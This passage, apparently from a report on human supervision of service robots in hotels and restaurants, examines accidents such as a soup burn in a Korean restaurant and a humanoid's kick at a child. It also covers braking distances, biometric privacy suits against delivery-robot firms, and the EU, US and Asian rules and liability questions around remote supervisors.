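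The operator could also press buttons to make the second robot ask questions, such as how much the souvenir cost. In one busy hour, the operators used these buttons about twice per conversation. Both operators were new to the museum, and Sakai and colleagues saw some of the handovers go smoothly. But they did not compare operators with and without the summary, so the effect of the summary itself is unknown. A summary could also pass on the robot's misunderstanding. If the robot records a lost bag but misses the medicine inside it, the supervisor will start with the wrong priority.

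Supervisors can practise on ordinary cases by taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift, as Bainbridge recommends. A hotel could have them handle the first few check-ins of every evening themselves. This would keep their knowledge of the booking system fresh and remind them what a normal case looks like. It would take perhaps half an hour of work that the robot would otherwise have done. None of the service-robot experiments here measured the benefit, but Bainbridge's reasoning is sound.

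Handling ordinary cases won't prepare supervisors for a rare one, such as a fire alarm during a group check-in. Bainbridge recommends simulators, and notes that a simple one is enough to teach a system's basic behavior. Trainers can rehearse events they know about but the supervisors don't. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general problem-solving methods, not just a list of responses.

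Limiting the number of robots per person is the easiest remedy to enforce, but the right limit is hard to choose. The aquarium operators had only two booths and still missed nearly a quarter of the second conversations, while Woowa's supervisor can look after more than 20 delivery robots. A hotel could start with two or three talking robots per supervisor, record how often guests give up before the supervisor arrives, and add another robot only while this stays rare at check-in time.

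## Accident reports and complaints: what has gone wrong

Giving each supervisor fewer robots helps with problems that take minutes to develop. But in November 2026, hot soup from a tray robot burned a child in a South Korean restaurant, probably too quickly for any supervisor to prevent it.

### Hot soup in a Korean restaurant

On the afternoon of 14 November, a young boy collided with a tray robot in a restaurant in Pocheon, north of Seoul, and the galbitang (beef short rib soup) it was carrying spilled onto his arm. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) describes the security-camera footage, which the broadcaster JTBC showed on 26 November. The boy was walking towards the robot, turned to look behind him and kept walking until he hit it.

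The boy had second-degree burns and needed treatment twice in the first week. Doctors want to check his recovery for a year.

민 (2026), in *서빙 로봇에 부딪친 아이, 갈비탕에 화상*, gives a slightly different sequence, in which the robot kept coming closer while the boy was looking back, and they collided just as he turned round to walk on. Better brakes might have helped him if the robot was still moving towards him while he faced the other way, but not if he walked into it after it had stopped. Neither account gives the robot's speed or mentions whether it braked.

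The boy's guardian took the case to JTBC to warn other people, and believes an adult could have the same accident. The guardian says the boy was not running or playing. The guardian complains about the design, saying that the robot had no cover or guard to contain a spill and that the hot dishes should have been on a lower shelf. The guardian is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and is also pursuing a criminal complaint. Neither The Korea Daily nor 민 reports a reply from the restaurant or names the robot's maker, so apart from the footage, they give only the guardian's side.

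Online commenters disagreed about who was to blame. Some thought the guardian should have watched the boy more closely. Others replied that a family restaurant should expect children to bump into its robots. The second argument is better as a point about design, because children in restaurants often look over their shoulders. A waiter could have collided with the boy too, but a waiter can call out or lift the tray out of the way.

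The lid is the better of the guardian's two suggestions. A low shelf keeps soup away from a child's face and arms but puts it within reach of a toddler's hands. A lid that stays on until the bowl reaches the table avoids that problem, though someone has to put it on and take it off. A restaurant could also have the robot carry only cold dishes and leave the soup to waiters.

### How much room a tray robot needs

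A rough calculation shows why a supervisor could hardly have prevented the burn. Suppose a child walks at speed w into the path of a robot that is moving at speed v. The brakes come on after a delay t and slow the robot at a steady rate a. For the robot to be standing still when they meet, the gap between them at the start must be at least

**gap = vt + v²/2a + w(t + v/a).**

The first two terms are the distance the robot covers, and the last is the distance the child covers in the meantime.

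Assume the child walks at 1 metre per second and the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The robot's sensors trigger the brakes after 0.1 seconds. A remote supervisor takes two seconds to trigger them, one to react and one for the link delay assumed earlier.

| Robot's speed | Gap needed with automatic braking | Gap needed if a remote supervisor brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.6 m | 3.3 m |
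| 0.8 m/s | 1.3 m | 4.7 m |
| 1.2 m/s | 2.1 m | 6.3 m |

In a dining room, a child can step out from behind a chair less than a metre from a robot. Only the slowest robot with automatic brakes would stop in time. The supervisor's figures are also generous, because they apply only if the supervisor is already watching this robot. Someone who looks after 20 robots would probably be watching another one. A waiter standing beside the robot avoids the video delay but still needs time to react and reach the stop button.

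Harder braking would shorten the gap, but it could also spill the soup. When a robot slows down, the soup rises at the front of the bowl by roughly the bowl's radius times the braking rate, divided by the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). If the braking starts abruptly, the soup first rises to about twice that height. In a bowl 20 cm across, abrupt braking at 1 metre per second squared raises the soup by about 2 cm, so if the bowl is filled to 2 cm below the rim, braking any harder would spill it.

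A tight lid keeps the soup in if a child hits the robot, and it lets the robot brake harder without spilling. At 0.8 metres per second, doubling the braking rate cuts the gap the robot needs to stop from 1.3 metres to about 0.7.

A child can still walk into a robot that has stopped, so the load matters as well as the speed and the brakes. Bumping into a stationary cabinet of cold noodles is unlikely to cause an injury that needs hospital treatment.

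Supervisors can do more before and after a collision than during one. A manager who learns that a robot brakes sharply for children ten times every Saturday can lower its speed limit or send it down another aisle. If a child is burned, a remote supervisor can alert the staff, but someone in the building has to cool the child's arm under running water and call for medical help.

### Humanoids among spectators and customers

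A humanoid robot can also hit people with its arms and legs, even when it stays in one place. In spring 2026, a Unitree G1 was giving a martial arts show at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China. According to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an Asia Business Daily report that cites the news agency Yonhap, a boy of kindergarten age leaned in close during a spinning kick, and the robot's foot hit him in the abdomen. He crouched down in pain but reportedly escaped serious injury.

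Lim estimates the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. Experts cited in the article said this could cause a small child severe pain and sometimes damage internal organs.

The boy's parents said that staff were operating the robot, and complained that the people in charge were indifferent afterwards and did not help, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Lim describes such shows as programmed routines. Both could be right, since an operator may start a routine by remote control and let the robot carry it out. In that case somebody had a way to stop the robot, but a spinning kick lasts only about a second.

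Prada (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". This is probably accurate and helps explain the accident. When a robot performs its kick correctly, there is no error for its software to detect, so nothing triggers a call for human help. A rope keeping the audience two or three metres away would have prevented the injury without any improvement in the software.

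According to Lim, the G1 had already injured a child in March, when it swung an arm during a dance at a festival in China. This matters to hotels because the concierge planned for the Novotel in Singapore reportedly has the same body and is meant to tell stories to families. A concierge does not need to kick or dance, so the hotel could have such movements removed from the robot's software and limit the speed of its arms. That would be more reliable than asking a receptionist to watch the children.

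A widely shared video from Russia is much weaker evidence. It shows a humanoid robot in an electronics shop in Saratov around the end of August 2026. A customer offers to shake hands, gets no response and pushes the robot. 新京报 reported that the robot then hopped and kicked at the customer, who dodged. Staff later sent the robot to be restarted.

The accounts differ on how easily staff stopped the robot. Monitor's *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko* (2026) reports that two employees had to step in and barely managed to stop it, while Novinky's *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil* says staff switched it off fairly quickly. Neither article gives an exact time.

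The shop may have staged the scene. Monitor notes that the shop published the video itself, which it would have had little reason to do unless it wanted publicity. The technology site iXBT (2026) adds in *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* that the woman behind the counter hardly reacted. Ameesha S (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* that some viewers asked whether a person was controlling the robot remotely. The shop had not commented when 新京报 and iXBT published their reports.

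The video is therefore poor evidence that humanoids retaliate when customers push them, but it raises the question of who can switch a robot off. If the only switch is on the robot's body, an employee has to reach past its moving arms. A wireless stop button behind the counter would be safer, as long as the staff on duty know where it is.

### When there is time to help

Other mishaps leave plenty of time for a person to step in. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a delivery robot that could do most of its job alone but could not get up after it ended up face down on a pavement in Los Angeles. A passer-by, Jag Gonzalez, put it back on its wheels. Three hours later, Gonzalez found a pedestrian kicking the same robot on another corner.

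A fallen robot is a good case for escalation because a sensor can easily detect the fall, and the worst result of a ten-minute wait is usually a cold meal. The remote supervisor cannot lift the robot, so the company needs someone nearby or has to rely on strangers to do it.

Strangers sometimes attack delivery robots. The Business Times reports that a crowd in Los Angeles surrounded and beat one, and that a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves slamming one onto the pavement, and the video got nearly 2.5 million views. Hotel robots are probably safer, because most of the people around them are registered guests and an employee is usually within earshot.

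Stopping and waiting is not always safe either. On 5 June 2026, a car in South Korea turned right into an alley and hit a delivery robot, according to *우회전하다 '배달 로봇' 들이받았는데* (김, 2026). The driver had been steering carefully around a pedestrian and a motorcyclist and did not see the robot. Han Moon-chul, a lawyer who discusses traffic accidents on YouTube, thought the driver was not at fault. Han said that people in the alley had moved aside, but the robot only stopped.

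Han has a point about the robot's behaviour, whatever the law says about fault. Automatic stopping works well in a dining room, where everything else that moves is slow and soft. In a traffic lane, a stationary robot is an obstacle that drivers may not see. Stopping can also be dangerous in a few places in hotels. If a luggage robot stops across a fire door during an evacuation, calling a busy supervisor may take too long, so staff should be able to push it aside by hand.

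### Complaints about cameras

Robots can also harm people without touching them. On 9 October 2026, two customers filed proposed class actions in Cook County, Illinois, against the delivery companies Coco and Serve. A court has yet to decide whether each customer may sue on behalf of many others.

The suits rely on Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act. Oberoi (2026) explains in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that a company that collects scans of people's faces or hands must tell them in writing why and for how long, and get their written consent. Mitchell Breidinger received a meal from a Coco robot in September 2025, and Barry Schain received three deliveries from Serve robots. Both say nobody told them about any collection of biometric data.

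The complaints allege that when customers unlock the compartment, cameras and laser scanners measure their faces and hands in three dimensions, and that the robots also scan passers-by on the pavement. The suit against Coco alleges that the company shares data with OpenAI to train artificial intelligence. According to the suit against Serve, that company licenses video and laser data to other companies for training their models.

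Both companies deny the allegations. Coco says it has not collected biometric data in Chicago and so has never shared any. Serve's denial is narrower. It says that its robots use cameras and sensors to navigate safely, that it does not use the data to identify individuals, and that it has not designed its systems to create biometric profiles. A company can record a detailed image of a customer's hand without trying to identify the customer. Much may depend on whether the court decides that such a recording counts as a scan under the law.

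The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. The suits may fail, but Serve has reason to take them seriously because it expects only $12 million in revenue for 2026. If 10,000 customers, an invented number, each won $1,000, the company would owe $10 million.

A hotel robot can collect more sensitive information than a delivery robot on a pavement. A reception robot may see a guest's face, passport, payment card and room number within two minutes. A robot delivering to a guest's bedroom door may see what the guest is wearing and who else is in the room. A supervisor who takes over sees all this too, possibly from another country and without the guest's knowledge.

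Good supervision conflicts with privacy. Continuous viewing catches more of the mistakes that trigger no alert, but it also lets strangers watch guests who need no help. If the robot sends video only with a call for help, supervisors see far fewer guests. But to brief a supervisor who joins late, the robot has to keep a recording of at least the last minute or so, and the hotel has to decide how soon to delete it.

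Companies also have a reason to keep such recordings, because robots can learn from them. A guest who agrees to let a supervisor sort out a lost booking has not obviously agreed to appear in training data. A hotel could delete the video after each case is closed, unless the guest gives permission to keep it. The hotel would lose some training examples, but many useful ones, such as footage of a jammed card slot, need not show the guest.

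Hotels must protect their service robots against intruders, because a machine with cameras, a map of the building and access to guest data would be valuable to a criminal.

### Why there is no accident rate

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. An accident rate requires the number of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation or encounters with customers. Both are missing for restaurant robots.

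Exposure to restaurant robots is clearly widespread in South Korea. *식당마다 '척척' 음식 나르는 로봇* (정, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 consumers in which 80.4% had used them. That figure does not show how often respondents encountered one, so someone who once ordered from a robot at a café counts the same as someone who eats beside one every day.

The number of injuries is even less certain. The Pocheon burn became news because the guardian contacted a television programme. A family that quietly accepted an insurer's offer would not have made the news. Suppose, for illustration, that Korean diners have 300 million encounters with tray robots a year. Three burns would be a rate of one in 100 million encounters and 300 would be one in a million, but the public record could look the same in both cases if insurers settled nearly all of the 300 privately.

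Even a reliable injury rate for serving robots would have to be compared with the rate for waiters, who would carry the bowls instead. Waiters also trip and spill soup on children. If they burn more customers per thousand bowls, the robot is the safer choice despite the burn in Pocheon. Neither of the two Korean accounts of that burn makes this comparison or cites an official count of injuries from serving robots. Some people who commented on the footage called for government action because serving robots have spread quickly without safety guidelines.

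A public register could be simple. For each injury, the operator could report the robot's speed and load, when the sensors first detected the person and when the brakes came on. Operators would also have to report their robots' total hours, because injury rates can't be calculated without them. Until a register exists, insurers are probably the best source, since they know how many claims they have paid and may know how many robots they cover.

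## Rules and standards: when a person must be in charge

Few laws require a business to keep a person near a working robot, and the clearest exception is for passenger aircraft. Most laws require the maker to build a safe machine, or to make sure customers know they are dealing with software, and let the employer decide on staffing.

### Cabin crew

US airlines must carry a minimum number of flight attendants, which depends on the number of seats on the aircraft. Under *14 C.F.R. § 121.391*, an aircraft with 51 to 100 seats needs two attendants. A larger one needs two plus one more for each 50 seats, or part of 50, above 100. A 180-seat aircraft therefore needs four attendants, two for the first 100 seats and two for the other 80.

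The required number of attendants depends on the number of seats, so the airline needs all four even if only 60 passengers turn up. It may need more, because if it used five attendants in the evacuation demonstration for the aircraft with its maximum number of seats, it can't later fly that layout with four.

In the European Union, the required number of flight attendants usually comes from the aircraft's certification documents. *FAQ n.45829* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, explains that airlines must use this number if the documents date from after 3 July 2017. If older documents give no number, the airline may instead count one attendant per 50 seats. For 180 seats that gives 3.6, which is rounded up to four. The American and European calculations give the same result for any single-deck aircraft with more than 50 seats.

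These minimums are set for safety, not for serving drinks. In British rules, which grew out of the EU's, the number depends largely on the aircraft's doors. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.CC.100 Number and composition of cabin crew* tells airlines to consider how many doors there are, where the crew sit in relation to them, and the work of opening them, deploying the slides and helping passengers through. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012) requires training in crowd control, firefighting and how to respond if a pilot is incapacitated. Crew also learn first aid, because the nearest ambulance may be hours away.

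American certification rules require makers of large airliners to show that everyone can leave a full aircraft within 90 seconds, using only half the exits. With 180 passengers, that means two people a second. Somebody has to check for fire outside before opening a door, and shout at passengers who stop to collect their bags.

A robot can't count as one of the four required attendants. European crew members must be at least 18, be medically fit and hold a certificate of training, so the rules are plainly written for humans. An airline may let a robot pour coffee, subject to the usual safety approvals, but this saves wages only if the airline currently carries more attendants than the minimum. An airline with four attendants on a 180-seat aircraft has none to replace. The robot also needs a secure place during take-off, landing and turbulence.

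A machine could in principle do some of the safety work, such as opening a door. But lawmakers would first have to rewrite the crew rules, and they would presumably want to see a full evacuation with a robot in the aisle. A remote supervisor could not replace the crew on board, because a crash may cut the video link when passengers need help.

### What European hotels and restaurants face

Hotels and restaurants in the EU have no general equivalent of the cabin crew rule, but several EU laws affect their robots. These laws take effect on different dates.

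| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products that reach the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, with rules for self-moving machines |
| 2 December 2027 | Human oversight of AI in listed high-risk uses, such as emotion recognition |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements for high-risk safety software in machines |

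The last two dates are later than lawmakers originally planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026.

### Telling guests that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people know it is an AI. The provider is normally the company that sells the system under its own name. A hotel that retrains a robot's software and puts it into service under the hotel's brand can become a provider too.

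The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots among the systems that Article 50 covers. These guidelines don't bind the courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

Article 50 makes an exception if it is obvious that the interaction is artificial. The Commission counts visible mechanical parts in favour of the exception, but rules it out for systems open to a public that includes people, such as children, for whom this is less obvious. A hotel lobby is open to such a public. People also can't tell from a robot's body whether an AI or a distant employee is speaking, as the experiment with video clips showed.

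Compliance takes little effort. According to the European Commission, a spoken sentence at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant", will usually be enough, but a musical tone or the word "assistant" alone will not. The robot must also say it is an AI when a guest asks, and may need to repeat the notice in riskier conversations, such as complaints. Calling the deployment a trial doesn't exempt it, because the exemption for research and testing excludes tests under real-world conditions.

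Having a supervisor in the background doesn't remove the duty to give notice either. The Commission warns providers not to use the mere possibility of human intervention to get around it. Answers are exempt only if a person, acting as the guest's main conversation partner, has properly reviewed and sent them. An avatar robot like those ANA uses in Japan would therefore need no notice in Europe, as long as an employee does the talking.

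Article 50's duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI doesn't require a hotel to tell guests that a human is listening, although guests may care more about that. EU data protection law partly fills the gap, because a hotel has to tell guests what personal data it collects, why, and who receives it. But guests can easily miss a privacy notice on a website.

### When a robot counts as high-risk

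Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule that a person must be in charge, but it covers only AI that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A supervisor must be able to override an output or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button. The design must also help supervisors stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine, as a hotel clerk does when pressing "confirm" without looking.

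Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a wanted person out of a crowd, where two people normally have to verify a match separately. It doesn't set a supervision ratio or a maximum waiting time.

A robot can become high-risk through its moving parts or its use. For moving parts, the law has two conditions: the AI must be a safety component or a regulated product itself, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe one such safety component, a factory vision system that detects a person near a robot and makes the robot stop or slow down. The Omnibus adds that software for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

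A tray robot is therefore more likely to be high-risk than a reception robot. If a neural network detects children and triggers a tray robot's brakes, it performs a safety function. The Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment when machine learning of this kind ensures safety, so both conditions appear to hold. If a conventional laser scanner stops the robot whatever the neural network does, a network failure is much less dangerous and the robot probably falls outside the high-risk category. Makers thus have a legal as well as a practical reason to keep the emergency braking simple.

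A reception robot that answers questions and takes payments can cause serious financial loss or inconvenience without being high-risk, because the draft guidelines exclude purely financial loss and inconvenience from "endangerment". A robot that handles room keys is a less certain case, because the draft mentions smart door locks as devices whose failure might endanger people. To be high-risk, that robot would also have to meet the condition about outside assessment. The guidelines are still a draft and predate the Omnibus, so a maker can't treat these examples as final.

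Emotion recognition is the most likely way for a reception robot to become high-risk under the AI Act. In the check-in example at the start, a robot that detected the guest's distress could call a person sooner. But the Act lists inferring emotions from a face or voice as a high-risk use, and the hotel must tell guests about it. Hotels would do better to start with a robot that reacts to a guest's words, such as "my medicine was in the bag", because this needs no biometric data and so avoids these rules.

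The Omnibus moves machinery, including robots in that category, to a part of the AI Act where most of the high-risk articles, including Article 14 on human oversight, no longer apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, which is fair, though nobody can judge the new requirements until the Commission publishes them.

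Older designs will stay outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for longer. If a maker lawfully sells the first unit of an emotion-reading reception robot before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling identical units after that date without meeting those rules. A hotel that buys a new robot in 2029 could therefore get one whose design never had to comply with Article 14.

Under the Omnibus, providers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) must already take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate the system on their behalf, including remote supervisors at a contractor. This duty covers all robots that use AI, whatever their risk level, but it is weak because the law explicitly doesn't require any particular level of knowledge.

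### Supervisors in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, deals with remote supervision more directly than the AI Act does. It covers "autonomous mobile machinery", which can travel and work safely without an operator's constant attention. Tray robots and luggage carriers appear to fit this definition.

Such a machine must either work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles that its movement could endanger. A restaurant can't fence off its robots, so the maker has to rely on detection. The machine itself must meet this requirement, even if a waiter is standing nearby.

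Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information remotely and stop the machine, restart it or move it to a safe position. The function must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or on a screen. It must also warn the supervisor of dangerous situations that need intervention. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

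If a hotel wants one person to look after 20 robots, the regulation accepts supervision that isn't continuous and sets no maximum number of robots. But a robot that depends on the supervisory function can't keep moving through the corridors after it loses its connection to the supervisor's console. The function is required only "where relevant", so a robot in a restaurant with waiters in the same room may not need remote supervision. Authorities have not yet shown how they will apply the phrase in restaurants.

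The permitted actions (stopping, starting and parking the robot) are also much narrower than teleoperation. If a supervisor used the robot's arm to pick up a dropped can, the maker would presumably have to treat that person as an operator with a remote control and meet the separate requirements for such controls.

### What the ISO standards leave out

Makers don't usually have to follow ISO standards, but following a recognized one helps show that a machine meets the law. ISO 13482, the main standard for service robots around people, dates from 2014. That edition covers "personal care robots", which include mobile servants, wearable devices that assist movement and machines that carry a person. It addresses hazards such as collisions, unstable loads and wrong decisions by the robot's software. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more broadly, including commercial ones.

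The 2014 standard covers remote control mainly as a feature of the machine. For example, a maker must consider what the robot does when a control device disconnects. The standard does not set what training a supervisor needs, how many robots one person may watch, or how quickly somebody must answer a call, so a robot that meets it could still leave a guest waiting eight minutes for help.

Robots that balance on two legs or two wheels create a difficulty that older standards didn't anticipate. Cutting the power to a tray robot leaves it standing still, but a standing humanoid falls over. A robot 1.3 metres tall can land on anyone within about that distance, so an emergency stop may itself injure someone.

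ISO is working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively to stay upright. It does not cover hotel lobbies, where guests are not trained to keep their distance as factory workers can be, and a toddler may hug the robot's leg. Until a standard covers humanoids among the public, a wheeled base that stays upright without power is the safer choice for a hotel.

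### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea has a certification system for outdoor robots. Since November 2023, a robot that passes the safety tests may use pavements if it weighs no more than 500 kg. Its speed limit depends on its weight:

| Weight of robot | Maximum speed | Energy of motion at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 kg | 15 km/h | 870 joules |
| Over 100 and up to 230 kg | 10 km/h | 890 joules |
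| Over 230 and up to 500 kg | 5 km/h | 480 joules |

The last column gives the kinetic energy (½mv²) of the heaviest robot in each class. The first two limits allow almost the same energy, so a heavier robot must move more slowly. The limit for the heaviest class is stricter still, which is sensible because a 500 kg machine can crush someone against a wall even at walking pace.

The certification tests check whether the robot stays in its permitted area and crosses the road properly, and the operator must carry insurance. Traffic law also requires whoever runs the robot not to endanger others. These rules don't apply to a tray robot inside a restaurant. The certification system therefore did not cover the robot that spilled soup on the boy in Pocheon, though it would have covered a delivery robot on the street in front of the restaurant.

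Japan's rules for hotel reception come much closer to requiring a person. Since 2018, hotels have been able to replace the front desk with equipment that lets staff check guests' identity by video and hand over keys properly. Under the health ministry's guidance, somebody should also be able to get to a guest in an emergency, normally within about ten minutes. A supervisor in another city can do the video check but can't provide that emergency response alone. Local governments may set stricter rules, such as requiring staff on the premises.

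A shared night employee could cover several small Japanese hotels under the ten-minute guideline. Cycling at an assumed 20 km/h, the employee could travel about 3.3 km in ten minutes, or less after allowing time to lock up and find the room. This makes a robot reception practical in central Tokyo but difficult for an isolated inn.

Japanese hotels also have to obtain passport details from foreign visitors without an address in Japan, and the authorities ask them to keep copies. This was one of the jobs that employees had to do for the robot dinosaurs at the Nagasaki hotel. By law, a hotel that refuses a guest should base its decision on objective facts and be able to explain its reasons on request, so a person must be able to justify the refusal even if a robot delivers it.

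In Japan, a 2023 reform allows small remotely operated delivery robots to use pavements at up to 6 km/h after the operator notifies the authorities. The law defines these robots as remotely operated, whereas the Korean system centres on certifying the robot.

In China, the planned "robot-run" hotel in Shenzhen will need at least some human staff. National hotel security rules, which date from 1987, require every hotel to have a security team or designated security personnel, and a machine can hardly be the person the police hold responsible for security. The rules also require hotels to check guests' identity documents at registration, though a machine can scan them.

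China's internet regulator went further in December 2025, when it published draft rules for AI with a human-like personality. The rules would require a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly mentions suicide or self-harm. They cover services that interact emotionally with users, so they probably wouldn't apply to a robot that only gives directions, but they might apply to a robot concierge that befriends guests. Few rules for conversational AI require escalation so directly, and a long queue for the supervisor would be dangerous in this situation.

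### Who is responsible for a wrong approval

Suppose a hotel in the EU buys a reception robot and hires a firm in Manila to supervise it. The robot proposes the wrong one of two bookings, the supervisor confirms it, and a guest walks into an occupied room. The startled occupant falls and breaks a wrist. The occupant could blame the hotel, the Manila firm, or the robot's maker.

The hotel is the most likely to pay first. It has a contract with the occupant, and in most legal systems a business is responsible for the people it uses to perform its contracts, even if another company employs them. Similarly, the European Commission considers that a company remains the deployer under the AI Act when contractors operate a system on its behalf and under its control. This doesn't decide who pays damages, but it makes it harder for the hotel to argue that the robot is another company's responsibility.

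Similarly, in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. But no supervisor had approved the chatbot's answer, and a small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind courts elsewhere.

The supervisor's employer, the firm in Manila, may also be liable. Employers are usually liable for careless work by their staff, and the hotel can try to recover its costs through the contract. The firm will have a good defence if the hotel gave one supervisor 20 robots and five seconds per decision. When two companies share a worker, courts in several countries look at who controlled the work. They have not settled how that test applies when one company employs the supervisor, another sets the queue, and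 the robot's software determines what appears on the screen.

Supervisors could also face criminal charges themselves. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company. The safety driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver was in the car and could brake, so the case is a poor guide to the liability of someone who confirms bookings from another continent. It does show that a supervisor with little influence over a system's design can be convicted when the company is not charged.

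The EU's revised Product Liability Directive changes the maker's liability for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The maker also remains liable for faults in later updates under its control. Robots on the market by that date stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have disagreed about whether that directive covers software as a product.

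If the robot's screen cut off the end of both names, so that Johansson and Johanson looked identical, the occupant would have a strong claim against the maker. The supervisor's carelessness would not reduce that claim, because the directive keeps the maker fully liable to the victim when a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not the money a guest loses by paying for the wrong room.

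The case is harder when the robot works as advertised. Suppose the maker states that 1% of proposed matches are wrong and tells hotels to have a person check each one. The maker can argue that the robot is safe with a careful supervisor. The occupant can reply that supervisors predictably stop checking after hundreds of correct proposals, and that a product must be safe in foreseeable use. The occupant's argument seems stronger to the extent that the maker designed the approval screen, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

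It is also unclear whether remote supervision can count as part of the product. The directive covers digital services without which a product can't perform one of its functions. Software that connects a robot to its supervisors could well qualify, but a supervisor's judgement looks more like ordinary labour, to which national negligence law applies. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to help victims with fault-based claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025, so the answer may differ between member states.

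A dispute over a wrong approval would depend largely on what the supervisor saw and for how long. A hotel can use its contracts to require the robot's maker and the supervision firm to keep a record of each proposal, the screen as it appeared and the time of the decision. It should also agree with them in advance who pays when the robot proposes a wrong action and the supervisor approves it, since otherwise each company will blame the other while the hotel compensates the guest.
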